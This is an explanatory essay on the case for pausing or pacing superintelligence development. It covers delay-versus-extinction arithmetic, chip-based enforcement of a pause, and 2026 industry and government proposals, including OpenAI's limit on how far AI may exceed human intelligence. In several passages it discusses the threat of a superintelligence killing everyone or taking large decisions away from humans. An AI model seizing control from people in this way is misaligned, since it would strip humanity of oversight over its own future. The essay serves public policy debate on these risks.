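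If superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would let 60 million people die, or 0.75% of the roughly eight billion alive. If the only danger were that AI would kill everyone, the delay would save more people now alive than it lost, provided it cut that risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% would justify a delay of more than six years. These assumptions favour haste, because no superintelligence could prevent every death at once, and the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born.

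The sum also leaves out humanity's influence over its future. If a superintelligence would keep people healthy but take every large decision away from them, delaying it would preserve humanity's say, but people it could have saved would die. Someone whose daughter has an incurable disease might reasonably choose the cure over that say. Narrower AI might find some of the same cures without forcing that choice on anyone, though probably more slowly.

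Another argument is that rivals won't wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calling a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues answer that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to build it. If that is true, an American rush might push China into racing too.

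Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* argues that a pause could hold. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Governments could use this to have factories switch from chips that can train new models to chips that can only run approved ones, so people would keep the benefits of existing AI. Secretly training a much better model would take hundreds of thousands of chips and months or years.

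The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If a secret project needed 200,000 chips today and that number halved every year, it would need about 200 after ten years, which would be far easier to hide. So a chip-based pause could give people time to make decisions, but might not give them unlimited time to reflect.

Enforcement has risks too. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, partly because regulators might concentrate power in a few companies. An authority that could inspect every data centre in the world might concentrate power on a larger scale. Whether that would be worse than an uncontrolled superintelligence depends on whether people could later take away the authority's powers. They could at least try, because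 they would be opposing other humans.

### What people tried to decide in 2026

The AI industry's attitude to slowing down changed during 2026. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). Anthropic compared the problem to nuclear arms control but thought it would be harder, because training an AI is easier to hide than a missile silo.

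In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask for a pause, and some had doubts about pacing. One signatory from Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking.

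In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked companies to admit outside evaluators, democracies to coordinate on safety standards and speed, and governments to seek a global agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the essay's argument that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

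All these efforts concern how quickly and carefully companies build AI. They could give people more time to decide who should hold power afterwards, but they don't propose an answer.

Two proposals published on 30 November come closer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

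They propose measuring the gap with tests that include perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity also wouldn't show whether people could still overrule the AI.

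On the same day, Amodei published a second essay, which asks for binding law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposals would let regulators block dangerous models and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's strategy requires it to be true because the company is itself racing towards superintelligence.

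Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A ban that held would keep decisions about civilisation's future with humans. It would also bind later generations, but their legislators could repeal it, whereas they might have no way to undo the creation of a superintelligence.

How far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer", according to Altman and Brockman. They don't explain how society would answer it, and their plan relies on standards shared among AI companies and gives governments no particular role. A few companies could therefore keep humans in control of AI by setting a limit that most people had no part in choosing.
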